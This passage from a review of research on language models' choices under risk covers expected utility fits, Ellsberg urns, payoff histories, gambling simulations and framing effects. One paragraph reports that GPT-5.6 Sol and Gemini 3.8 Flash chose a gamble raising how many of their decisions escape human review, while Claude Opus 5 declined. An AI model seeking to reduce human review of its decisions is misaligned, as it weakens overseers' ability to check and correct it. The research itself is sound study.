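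Some of the mistakes that Cho and Koshiyama found are stable in this sense. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110 at both temperatures they tried. Warning it about optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points. Across 17 models and six languages, the sums varied almost five times as much between models as between languages within a model. Training also shifted the sums in a consistent direction within each model family. The sum was higher in the chat version than in the untuned version for all four Llama pairs, and lower for all five Qwen pairs.

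A model that makes a consistent mistake on one kind of question may not make the same mistake on another. In a small pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. The two scores added up to about 63. Someone who used the model's probability estimates to correct these scores would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

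The cause also matters when the owner wants to change the model's behaviour, because a calculator can fix arithmetic errors but won't change an aversion to risk.

### Tests that separate the two

The table shows what three models would do if offered a 50% chance of $100. The error-prone model maximizes expected value but picks the wrong option 20% of the time. The misreading model maximizes expected value but treats 50% as 35%. The risk-averse model reads the odds correctly and has a certainty equivalent of $35.

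| Test | Error-prone | Misreading | Risk-averse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses a sure $40 over a sure $50 | 20% | never | never |
| Gambles when the alternative is $40 | 80% | never | never |
| Gambles when the alternative is $60 | 20% | never | never |
| States the chance of $100 | usually 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Gambles against $40 once the prompt gives the gamble's average as $50 | 80% to 100% | always | never |

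Dominance checks and offering a range of sure sums identify the error-prone model. Only the last two tests distinguish the misreading model from the risk-averse one. Asking about the chance of $100 is less reliable, because a model may repeat "50%" correctly and still use the wrong weight when it chooses.

Telling the model a gamble's average payout keeps it from miscalculating the average, but may also suggest that it should maximize it. A risk-averse model might then gamble to follow that hint. To check, the experimenter can use a separate condition with a different true statement, such as that the gamble pays nothing half the time. If the model moves towards the sure sum as readily after that statement as after being given the average, it is probably responding to emphasis rather than correcting a mistake.

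The experimenter can also keep the same numbers but ask the model to choose for a client who wants the highest average payoff. If the model still refuses the gamble as often as before, it is probably miscalculating. If it now accepts, it can do the arithmetic when asked, and its refusals when given no goal may come from risk aversion or from not calculating at all.

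## Reasoning models and the calculation of expected value

A model that works out both expected values before it answers should avoid many of these mistakes. In experiments with simple gambles, models that reason first choose almost exactly like an agent that cares only about expected money. This doesn't show that they are indifferent to risk, because almost any sensible expected-utility maximizer would be close to risk-neutral over the sums in most of these experiments, and so would a model that treats each question as an arithmetic problem.

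### Two groups of models

Ge and colleagues recorded how often each of 20 models, and 360 human participants as a group, chose a given option in each version of each question. They then correlated these rates with those of *economicus*, their risk-neutral benchmark.

The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or below across groups. The open models split in the same way.

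None of the commercial models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues attribute this to the gambles they selected for the study, which resemble the classic problems where people depart from expected value. The conversational models' low scores also depend on the mix of questions, because these models moved much further from *economicus* when they saw records of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities.

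A model can have a high correlation with *economicus* without reliably choosing the better-paying option. If it picked that option in 60% of trials on every question, its correlation would be 1, because its choice rates would rise and fall with those of *economicus*. The reasoning models were very decisive, which rules this out. A more serious limitation is that a fairly risk-averse agent could make the same choices as *economicus* on the three pairs of lotteries. The table shows which agents with utility x^α make the same choice as *economicus* when the amounts are gains.

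| Options | Expected values | Values of α that give the same choice as *economicus* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of $100, or 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | above 0.73 |
| 80% chance of $5,000, or a sure $3,500 | $4,000 and $3,500 | above 0.63 |
| 10% chance of $7, or 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | below 1.24 |

An agent with α = 0.75 therefore agrees with *economicus* on all three pairs. Yet it values a 50% chance of $100 at only about $40, so it is risk-averse.

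### Training or writing out the steps

Researchers can compare conversational and reasoning versions of the same open model. One such pair is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is conversational, and the reasoning version that its developers trained for mathematics. According to the fitted parameters, the conversational version chooses almost randomly over losses, while the mathematics version chooses almost deterministically. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B also came closer to *economicus* than their conversational counterparts. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

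The Olmo models complicate this conclusion. Their developers built the conversational 7B model from an early version of the reasoning model, so it had already been through the first stage of reasoning training. When the probabilities were stated, that early version chose almost exactly as *economicus* does, but the conversational model did not. Training in mathematics may give a model the ability to calculate, but later training can evidently stop it from using that ability here.

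Tak and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because some of their models can run with thinking on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so training alone can't explain a difference in choices. The models' willingness to gamble often hardly changed with the expected values when thinking was off, but it changed sharply when thinking was on. Writing out intermediate steps therefore has a large effect of its own, at least in these small models.

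Asking a model to explain its choice is not an adequate substitute for reasoning. Most conversational models came closer to *economicus* when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from *economicus* with either request. A model that gives its answer first and explains afterwards has chosen before doing any arithmetic. Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it, so their result is weak evidence on whether calculation helps.

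Newer models may no longer need to write out the calculation for an easy gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning, although half of the prompts asked for reasoning in the answer. The average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

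The older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason in the answer and when the prompt listed all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the gamble's average and compare it with the alternatives. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore suspect that newer models have become more stable and more risk-neutral because they calculate expected value more often. This would make their choices more stable because a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded.

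### Where the choice switches

Tak and colleagues used gambles near the point where a risk-neutral agent switches. The sure sum S was $10, $20, $50 or $100, and the gamble paid G with probability p between 30% and 70%. They chose G so that the gamble's expected value was between 5% and 15% above or below S. With a sure $50 and a 40% chance of winning, for example, the prize ranged from about $106 to $144. The risk-averse agent with α = 0.75, which passed all three earlier comparisons, would turn down nearly every favourable gamble in this set.

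They summarized the choices with the curve

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·(p·G − S) + b)).

This is the logistic rule from the first section with dollars in place of utilities, so with no lean (b = 0) a model takes the gamble half the time when the two expected values are equal. If the gamble's expected value is instead $3 more than the sure sum, the model takes it about 95% of the time at τ = 1 and about 57% of the time at τ = 0.1.

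With thinking on, the curve for Qwen3-4B rises steeply near zero. The model almost always gambles when the gamble has the higher expected value and almost never when it has the lower. The prompts for this task did not tell the model to maximize its money. Each answer was again the model's most likely one, so the steepness reflects agreement across different amounts, probabilities and wordings rather than across repeated samples.

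They then estimated the shape of the utility function and the weighting of probabilities. For utility they used x^ρ, which is linear when ρ = 1. For the weights they used a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed,

w(p) = e^−(k·(−ln p)^a),

which returns p unchanged when k and a are both 1. If a falls to 0.65, a 10% chance counts as about 18%. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, ρ was close to 1 and the weighting curve was close to a straight line.

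Here too, utility curvature and probability weighting can offset each other, even with gambles at several probabilities. Suppose an agent has square-root utility and also replaces every probability by its square root. If the gambles otherwise pay nothing, it gambles when √p·√G is greater than √S, which is exactly when p·G is greater than S, so it makes the same choices as an expected-value maximizer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Qwen3-4B values such gambles at their expected value, but weaker evidence that its utility and its probability weights are each linear.

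In the loss task, the model chose between getting nothing and a coin toss that would win or lose money. The possible gain and loss each ranged from $5 to $14, in every combination. Tak and colleagues fitted a similar curve with separate coefficients for the gain and the loss, and estimated λ from the ratio of the two. With thinking on, λ was about 1 for the Qwen3 models, so a $10 loss and a $10 gain roughly cancelled out. For several models with thinking off, the fit implied that larger losses made them more willing to accept the toss, which reflects a failure to handle the question rather than a preference for losing money.

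### Why small gambles reveal so little

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility theory allows very little risk aversion over small sums, because even modest risk aversion at small stakes implies absurd risk aversion at large ones (summarized in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, 2026).

If an agent would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 however rich it was, the next $110 is worth no more to it than the last $100. A dollar it might win is therefore worth, on average, at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar it might lose. A risk-averse agent values each further dollar less than the one before, so a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom.

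Because the agent refuses the toss at every level of wealth, the same drop occurs over each additional $210. An agent that becomes $10,500 richer goes through 50 such drops. An extra dollar is then worth at most (10/11)^50 of its original value, which is less than 1%.

These drops imply a bizarre attitude to larger bets. All the money the agent could ever win is worth at most 2,310 of its present dollars, because the series 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) sums to 2,310. As the agent's wealth falls, each dollar becomes more valuable to it, so losing $1,700 is equivalent to losing more than 2,400 present dollars. The agent would therefore refuse a coin toss that could lose it $1,700, even if winning paid $1 billion.

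A sensible agent would not fit this description, so if it maximizes expected utility, it must accept the original toss at most levels of wealth. Wealth has a strong effect on the square-root agent from the first section. It valued a 50% chance of $100 at $25 when it had nothing else. If it already owns $50,000, it values the same gamble at about $49.99.

The largest sure sum in the risk task was $100, so an agent with ordinary savings that was quite cautious about its total wealth would produce nearly the same steep curve as Qwen3-4B. The result rules out strong caution over small sums, but it doesn't show whether the model would accept the same terms with a house at stake.

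Rabin's argument assumes that the agent adds any winnings to what it already owns. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not require this. An agent could have a utility function for the winnings from each question separately, and could then consistently be as cautious about $10 as about $10 million. A language model has no savings, so it is unclear what it should add the winnings to. Questions about an investor's whole portfolio avoid this problem because the risk applies to a large share of the investor's money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used such questions, with one-letter answers, and found universal risk aversion. This result is therefore compatible with models being nearly risk-neutral over a few dollars.

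### A preference or an exercise

A model that always takes the higher expected value may have risk-neutral preferences over money, or it may treat a question with two tidy lotteries as a textbook exercise and give the answer it judges correct. Both explanations predict the same choices over small sums, and ordinary risk aversion combined with comfortable wealth predicts almost the same ones.

The models' responses to role-play make the exercise explanation more plausible. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected values. In one example, it chose to save one life for certain over an option that would save at least three, even though it had calculated that the second option would save 3.5 on average. It chose this way because it had been told to act frightened. The model can apparently calculate expected values and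 still give whatever answer it takes the prompt to require.

When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations, its gambling fell more gradually and still depended on expected value. Some of the model's behaviour under risk can therefore change without an instruction to play a role.

One way to look for a stable attitude to risk is to raise the stakes to life-changing sums. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a 50/50 gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised that expected value from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the expected value each model's certainty equivalent lay. The last row is calculated for an agent that starts with $50,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of its total wealth.

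| Agent | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Logarithmic utility with $50,000 | almost none | 13% |

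GPT-5.6 Sol follows the pattern expected utility theory predicts, showing no visible caution at $10 and some at $10 million. This is evidence against a fixed risk-neutral preference, and against the idea that the model simply calculates the average whatever the amounts. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also become more cautious as the stakes rise, but they are already too cautious at $10. An agent with logarithmic utility would show a 5% shortfall at $10 only if it owned about $15 in total.

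Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the size of the stakes affects the models' choices. The models may be imitating people, who tend to be more cautious with larger sums, or they may have been trained to be careful when a decision looks important. Either would make the shortfall grow with the stakes, even if the models had no stable utility function for wealth.

Varying the decision-maker's stated wealth would be a sharper test than changing the prize, because the lotteries could stay the same. Suppose a model chooses between a sure $450 and a 50% chance of $1,000, first for someone with $500 in savings and later for someone with $5 million. With $500 in savings, the logarithmic agent takes the $450, because the gamble is worth only $366 to it. With $5 million, it gambles, because the gamble is worth almost exactly $500. A risk-neutral agent gambles both times, and so does a model that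 ignores the savings and just calculates expected value.

Outcomes other than money are better for testing whether a model has a risk-neutral preference or is treating the choice as a calculation exercise, because a preference for money gives it no reason to maximize tokens that buy nothing. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens, the risk-neutral value, whether the worthless tokens went to itself, a person or another AI system. It gave the same value when Mikaelson and colleagues told it that the tokens determined how many processor cores an AI system would receive, or that each was worth $10 to a person. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied with who would benefit, from 9.10 tokens for itself to 7.98 for a person.

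In a more realistic scenario, the models chose between a risky and a safe option that set how many of their decisions they could make without human review. The risky option allowed either 80 or 10 out of every 100, with equal probability, for an average of 45. When the safe option guaranteed 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both calculated the average and gambled. Claude Opus 5 took the safe option even when it guaranteed only 14. It noted that the gamble had a higher average but wrote that it should not be maximizing autonomy.

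A model that wanted more autonomy would also have gambled, but the printed answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini mention only the expected-value calculation. This fits well with the explanation that the models treated the question as an exercise, though a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini did not decide every scenario by calculating expected value. Both were strongly risk-averse in a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, although they were close to risk-neutral in most of the other twelve. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. In the pension scenario, it used ordinary expected-utility reasoning about a large stake, explaining that although the riskier fund had the higher expected return, a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them.

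The models' caution was least stable when a bad result was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In some of these scenarios, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximize that number. Their caution hardly changed when the prompt described a concrete consequence, such as a bridge closing. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that when the bad result is only a lower number, the prompt leaves open whether the model should maximize the number or show restraint, so the model has to resolve this again in every answer.

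## Choices when the probabilities are not given

A model needs probabilities to calculate a gamble's expected value. Nearly all the gambles so far included them, but most real decisions don't. A bank never knows the exact chance that a borrower will default, and at best has a record of similar loans. Experimenters imitate this by leaving out the odds or replacing them with a list of past payoffs. Some models that follow stated odds almost perfectly choose very differently under these conditions.

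### Ellsberg's two urns

Expected utility theory still applies when the probabilities are not given, if the agent supplies its own. In subjective expected utility, the version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent acts as if it had assigned a probability to every relevant event. The theory doesn't specify what these probabilities should be, but the agent has to use the same ones in every choice.

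In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of preferences that no expected-utility maximizer can have. In a version with 50 balls per urn, one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $30, and also when black does.

Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn, and let $0 have utility 0. Preferring the known urn for the bet on red means

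0.5·u(30) > q·u(30), so q < 0.5.

Preferring it for the bet on black means

0.5·u(30) > (1 − q)·u(30), so q > 0.5.

No value of q meets both conditions. Risk aversion can't explain the pair either, because u(30) cancels out of both lines.

Economists call uncertainty without given probabilities "ambiguity" and call an agent that avoids it "ambiguity-averse". In one theory, maxmin expected utility, the agent considers a range of probabilities and values each bet using the worst one for that bet. If the agent thinks q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, it treats a bet on either colour from the unknown urn as a 30% chance of winning. It therefore prefers the known urn's 50% chance, whichever colour it is betting on.

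People differ widely in how they respond to ambiguity. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided their money among three assets, each of which paid off in a different state of the world. The participants knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3 and that states 1 and 3 had a combined probability of 2/3, but they did not know how likely state 1 or state 3 was on its own.

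Ellsberg's contradiction can arise here too. Suppose someone buys more of the asset for state 2 than of a cheaper asset for state 1. With a single set of probabilities, this makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below 1/3. If the same person also buys more of the asset for state 2 than of a cheaper asset for state 3, state 3 must have a probability below 1/3 as well. But the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities can explain both choices.

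On average, the participants were only mildly ambiguity-averse. A theory that allows for ambiguity aversion described 43% of them better, while a theory that gives each state a fixed probability of 1/3 described 45% of them better.

### Which urn the models choose

Language models vary less than people do. Tak and colleagues had small open models choose between drawing from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and drawing from one with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio in nearly every trial, a much stronger tendency than people typically show. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct seemed neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options. Qwen3-8B chose erratically, and its answers changed when thinking was switched on or off.

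Because every bet was on red, these answers don't violate expected utility. A model that thinks red is slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn should take the known urn every time. The near-100% rates are also little evidence of how strongly a model prefers the known urn, since a slight but consistent preference produces the same rate as a strong one.

The preference for the known urn may not be very firm. When Tak and colleagues added a pattern associated with sadness to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, the model chose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Sadness has a similar effect on people. Telling the model to act sad, however, made it choose the known urn slightly more often.

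Bini and colleagues took their question from the part of Ellsberg's paper that asks about both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the typical human answer in all 100 runs. The models did not agree this fully on any of the other five questions about preferences. GPT-4 had also failed an Ellsberg problem in the study by Nobandegani and colleagues.

Even choosing the known urn for both colours doesn't strictly violate expected utility if the model has to name an urn. An agent with q = 0.5 is indifferent both times and may break both ties in favour of the known urn. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by raising the unknown urn's prize to $31. Whatever q is, the unknown urn then offers at least an even chance of a larger prize on one of the two colours, so an agent that still chooses the known urn for both can't be maximizing expected utility.

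### Measuring consistency when beliefs are unknown

Unstated odds also make it harder to score a model's choices in practical tasks. Suppose a model has to decide which insurance claims a human should investigate. Nobody has a list of correct answers, and experts would disagree about what should be on it. Scoring the model by outcomes would reward luck as well as good decisions.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead estimates how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, given some set of beliefs and utilities. The choice rule extends the logistic rule to any number of options:

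P(option i) = e^(τ·EUᵢ) / (e^(τ·EU₁) + e^(τ·EU₂) + …).

EUᵢ is the expected utility of option i, calculated from the agent's own probabilities on a scale with fixed endpoints. A higher τ again means less noisy choices. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 10 and more than 99% of the time at τ = 50.

The fit has to estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities along with τ. A change in beliefs can offset a change in utilities, much as probability weights and curvature offset each other in the prospect-theory fits. An expected utility of 0.4 might come from a 40% chance of an outcome with utility 1, or from an 80% chance of an outcome with utility 0.5. In simulations where the true values were known, Helzner recovered τ well but learned little about the beliefs and utilities separately. Adding lotteries with stated odds, which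 should help in principle, narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns at different sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature should lower τ. Helzner detected a temperature effect on τ in two of the four combinations of model and task. This result is a check on the method, not a finding about the models' attitudes, and Helzner presents it as an illustration.

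The method can't detect ambiguity aversion, as Helzner also points out. Suppose an agent always takes the known urn, whichever colour wins. The method fits a single q for the unknown urn, and if a value of q makes one of these choices likely, it makes the other unlikely. The best fit therefore treats both choices as coin flips, so regular behaviour looks like indifference or noise.

### Learning the odds from past payoffs

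An agent can calculate from a record of past payoffs, but the record may be misleading. An event with a 5% chance on each draw has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%, of never appearing in 20 independent draws. With 100 draws, this falls to 0.6%.

Even an agent that reads the record perfectly can therefore choose wrongly. Suppose a bet wins $10 with a 95% chance and loses $300 otherwise, so it loses $5.50 on average. An agent that sees 20 past results and treats their average as the bet's true average will accept the bet only if none of them is a loss, which happens 36% of the time. If it sees 100 results, it will still accept about 26% of the time, because a record with up to three losses shows an average profit.

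This helps explain the description-experience gap in human choice. People tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are when they read the probabilities, but less likely than they are when they learn about a gamble by sampling its outcomes. Some of this gap arises because the samples people draw happen to include too few of the rare events.

Ge and colleagues tested a related difference in their 20 models. Instead of stating the odds, they showed each option as a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from the same three pairs of lotteries. A model might see $100 fifteen times and $0 five times. They described the options only as histories of past payoffs, so the model also had to assume that the next payoff would follow the same pattern.

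The whole list of outcomes stays in the prompt, whereas in the classic human experiments people draw the outcomes one at a time and have to remember them. Ge and colleagues therefore call the difference in choices a description-history gap.

The switch to histories had only a modest effect on the commercial reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the risk-neutral benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro moved somewhat further away. The commercial conversational models changed a lot, choosing less like the benchmark and more like people. Most of the open reasoning models also shifted a lot, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself prevent this shift.

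The table gives the prospect-theory parameters α and γ that Ge and colleagues fitted. Both are 1 for an agent that maximizes expected value. The last column gives the correlation between the fitted and actual choice rates with histories.

| Agent | α and γ, stated odds | α and γ, histories | Correlation, histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 and 0.81 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 and 0.81 | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.98 |
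| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 and 0.84 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 and 0.80 | 1.07 and 0.98 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 and 0.82 | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 and 0.89 | 1.57 and 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 and 2.17 | 1.53 and 0.74 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 and 0.79 | 0.98 and 0.92 | 0.53 |

The reasoning models look more risk-neutral with histories than with stated odds, probably because the histories constrain the fit better. Each random history has slightly different frequencies, so it amounts to a new pair of lotteries, whereas the condition with stated odds has only three pairs. The histories are therefore better evidence than the stated odds that these three models are risk-neutral.

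The parameters mean much less for the conversational models, because prospect theory predicts their choices poorly. Counting errors are a plausible cause. A model that must answer with one letter can't write down a tally of 100 payoffs, so it has to guess the averages. Ge and colleagues rule out a shortage of memory, since 100 payoffs take up a tiny part of the text these models can process, and many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20. But they didn't test whether the models count correctly. Adding the tally to the prompt would show how much of the gap remains when the models don't have to count.

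The human participants showed the opposite pattern, with choices closer to expected value when they saw histories than when they read stated odds. Ge and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but it fits the older research fairly well. If people overweight rare events when they read the odds, a format that weakens this tendency can bring their choices closer to expected value.

The fitted parameters add little support, because the confidence interval for γ with stated odds runs from 0.01 to 2.21. The reasoning models changed little between stated odds and histories, so Ge and colleagues think they probably look more human with histories because people's choices shifted.

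### Gambling with feedback

An agent that gambles repeatedly also has to decide how to respond to the latest outcome. Ge and colleagues gave models a finished record, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had them choose repeatedly. In *LLM agents display human biases but exhibit distinct learning patterns*, they conclude that models show human biases but learn differently from people. If models and people can learn differently and still make similar choices, similar average choices are weak evidence that they choose by a similar process.

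In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine. Two were small open models (Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and four were commercial (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini). Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Only some prompts stated the odds.

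The models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games when every bet was $10. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from about 5% to 72%, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest. Larger bets alone could explain part of this increase, so Lee and colleagues tested three of the commercial models with both a fixed bet and a free choice of any amount up to the same limit. At every limit, the models went bankrupt more often on average when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

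In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 each round, in 5% when it picked one stake and kept it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new stake after a loss.

The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model often placed no bet when the stake was fixed. A player who loses $70 also has only $30 left, too little to bet $70 again. A fixed stake may therefore have prevented bankruptcy by ending the game.

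The figures for loss chasing also need careful interpretation. After a loss, the models that could choose their stakes raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58% on average, compared with 28% after a win. But Lee and colleagues count every decrease as zero when averaging. A model that randomly doubled its share half the time and halved it the other half would therefore show an average rise of 50%. A loss also shrinks the balance, so the share rises even if the bet stays the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and describe the measure as one of exposure to risk after losses.

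The bankruptcies are harder to reconcile with expected-utility maximization. A risk-neutral or risk-averse maximizer should stop at once when the prompt states the odds. If the prompt omits them, a few small bets might be worth making to learn about the machine, but a run of losses is then a reason to bet less.

But an agent that wants to reach a target can have a good reason to take large risks. Suppose it wants to turn $100 into $200 on this slot machine and cares about nothing else. If it bets $10 at a time, it will succeed about a quarter of the time, because each bet loses money on average. A single bet of $50 gives it a 30% chance of reaching $200 immediately, and if it loses, it still has $50 for another attempt.

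The models' behaviour partly fits this explanation. In a second game, they chose between a safe exit and three gambles that lost money on average. The most and least variable gambles had the same average loss. Asking the models to set their own goals raised the share of choices going to the most variable gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%, and the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%.

An agent with a fixed target would stop on reaching it, but when the models were asked to set goals, they raised them during play in nearly half of the games. No single utility function over final money explains the choices of an agent whose goals keep changing. It is unclear how far this applies to current reasoning models, since most of the six models tested are small or conversational ones from 2024 and 2025.

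### Why models avoid the unknown urn

A simple rule could produce both the urn results and the steep curves of the previous section, where thinking models gambled as soon as the odds were slightly favourable: maximize expected value, and break ties towards whatever seems safer. If a model has no reason to think red more or less likely than black, both urns offer an even chance of the same prize. Their expected values are then equal, so a model following this rule would always pick the known urn. Some of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested behaved this way when they declined every stock purchase whose possible gain equalled its possible loss.

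A small bonus on the unknown urn would distinguish tie-breaking from ambiguity aversion. If the known urn pays $30, a model that is only breaking ties should switch when the unknown urn pays $31. A risk-neutral maxmin agent that considers probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 should keep choosing the known urn until the unknown urn pays more than $50.

A model might also avoid the unknown urn because someone could have filled it to make the model lose. That would be reasonable in the experiment by Tak and colleagues, where only red won. But it can't justify choosing the known urn for both colours, since an urn with few red balls has many black ones. Letting the model name the winning colour would remove this reason for avoiding the unknown urn.

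The models may instead be repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle. Fame alone doesn't explain the results, because Bini and colleagues also asked famous probability questions, and the models often answered those correctly rather than as people typically do. For example, none of the four main models committed the gambler's fallacy. But textbooks call the gambler's fallacy a mistake, whereas many economists defend ambiguity aversion as reasonable. A model that had learned both views from its training text would avoid the gambler's fallacy and still show ambiguity aversion.

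Models are less likely to rely on recall in an unfamiliar problem, and the payoff histories suggest one. Ge and colleagues used histories for both options, so their models couldn't avoid ambiguity. An experimenter could instead offer a choice between a gamble with stated odds and one described only by a record of past payoffs with the same frequencies, then find the smallest bonus that makes the model choose the second. An ambiguity-averse agent should demand a smaller bonus for a record of 100 payoffs than for one of 20, because the longer record leaves less doubt about the odds. A model that picks the stated odds only to break a tie should switch for a tiny bonus, whatever the record's length.

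## Framing effects and reversals between choosing and pricing

In expected utility theory, a lottery's value doesn't depend on how the question describes it or on whether the agent is choosing or pricing it. People often violate both requirements. They switch options when the experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, and they choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Experiments on language models have found similar patterns, although several of these experiments changed more than the wording or the type of question.

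### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for sure. The other had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the other programme had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

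The programmes are the same in both versions. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, the choice is always between

u(200) and (1/3)·u(600) + (2/3)·u(0).

An expected-utility maximizer may prefer either option, depending on its attitude to risk, but the wording can't change its preference. Prospect theory allows the preference to change because it treats survivors in the first version as gains and deaths in the second as losses, and it predicts more risk-taking with losses.

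Some people may switch because they read the options differently. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret the numbers. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the first wording makes the sure programme better than the exact number implies and the second makes it worse, so they can switch without being inconsistent.

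### The same choice in money

A version with money is harder to misread. Kahneman and Tversky told people they had been given $1,000, then offered them either another $500 for sure or a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second question, the initial gift was $2,000, and the choice was between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both sure options leave $1,500, and both gambles leave $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Most people took the sure $500 in the first question and gambled in the second.

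Bini and colleagues used this pair as one of their six questions about preferences. They put both versions in one prompt and told the model to treat them as separate. They classified choosing the sure option both times as rational, and switching the way people usually do as human-like. They classified gambling both times as "other", although a risk-seeking expected-utility maximizer would do that.

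They also asked ten questions about beliefs, which test probability judgements such as how much to infer from a small sample. The table shows how many questions of each kind their four main models answered mostly in the stated way, over 100 runs per question.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
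| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally but the preference questions less rationally. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, answered five belief questions rationally, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two. Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computation help a model find the statistically correct answer. A single preference question usually has no correct answer, because the error is an inconsistency between two answers.

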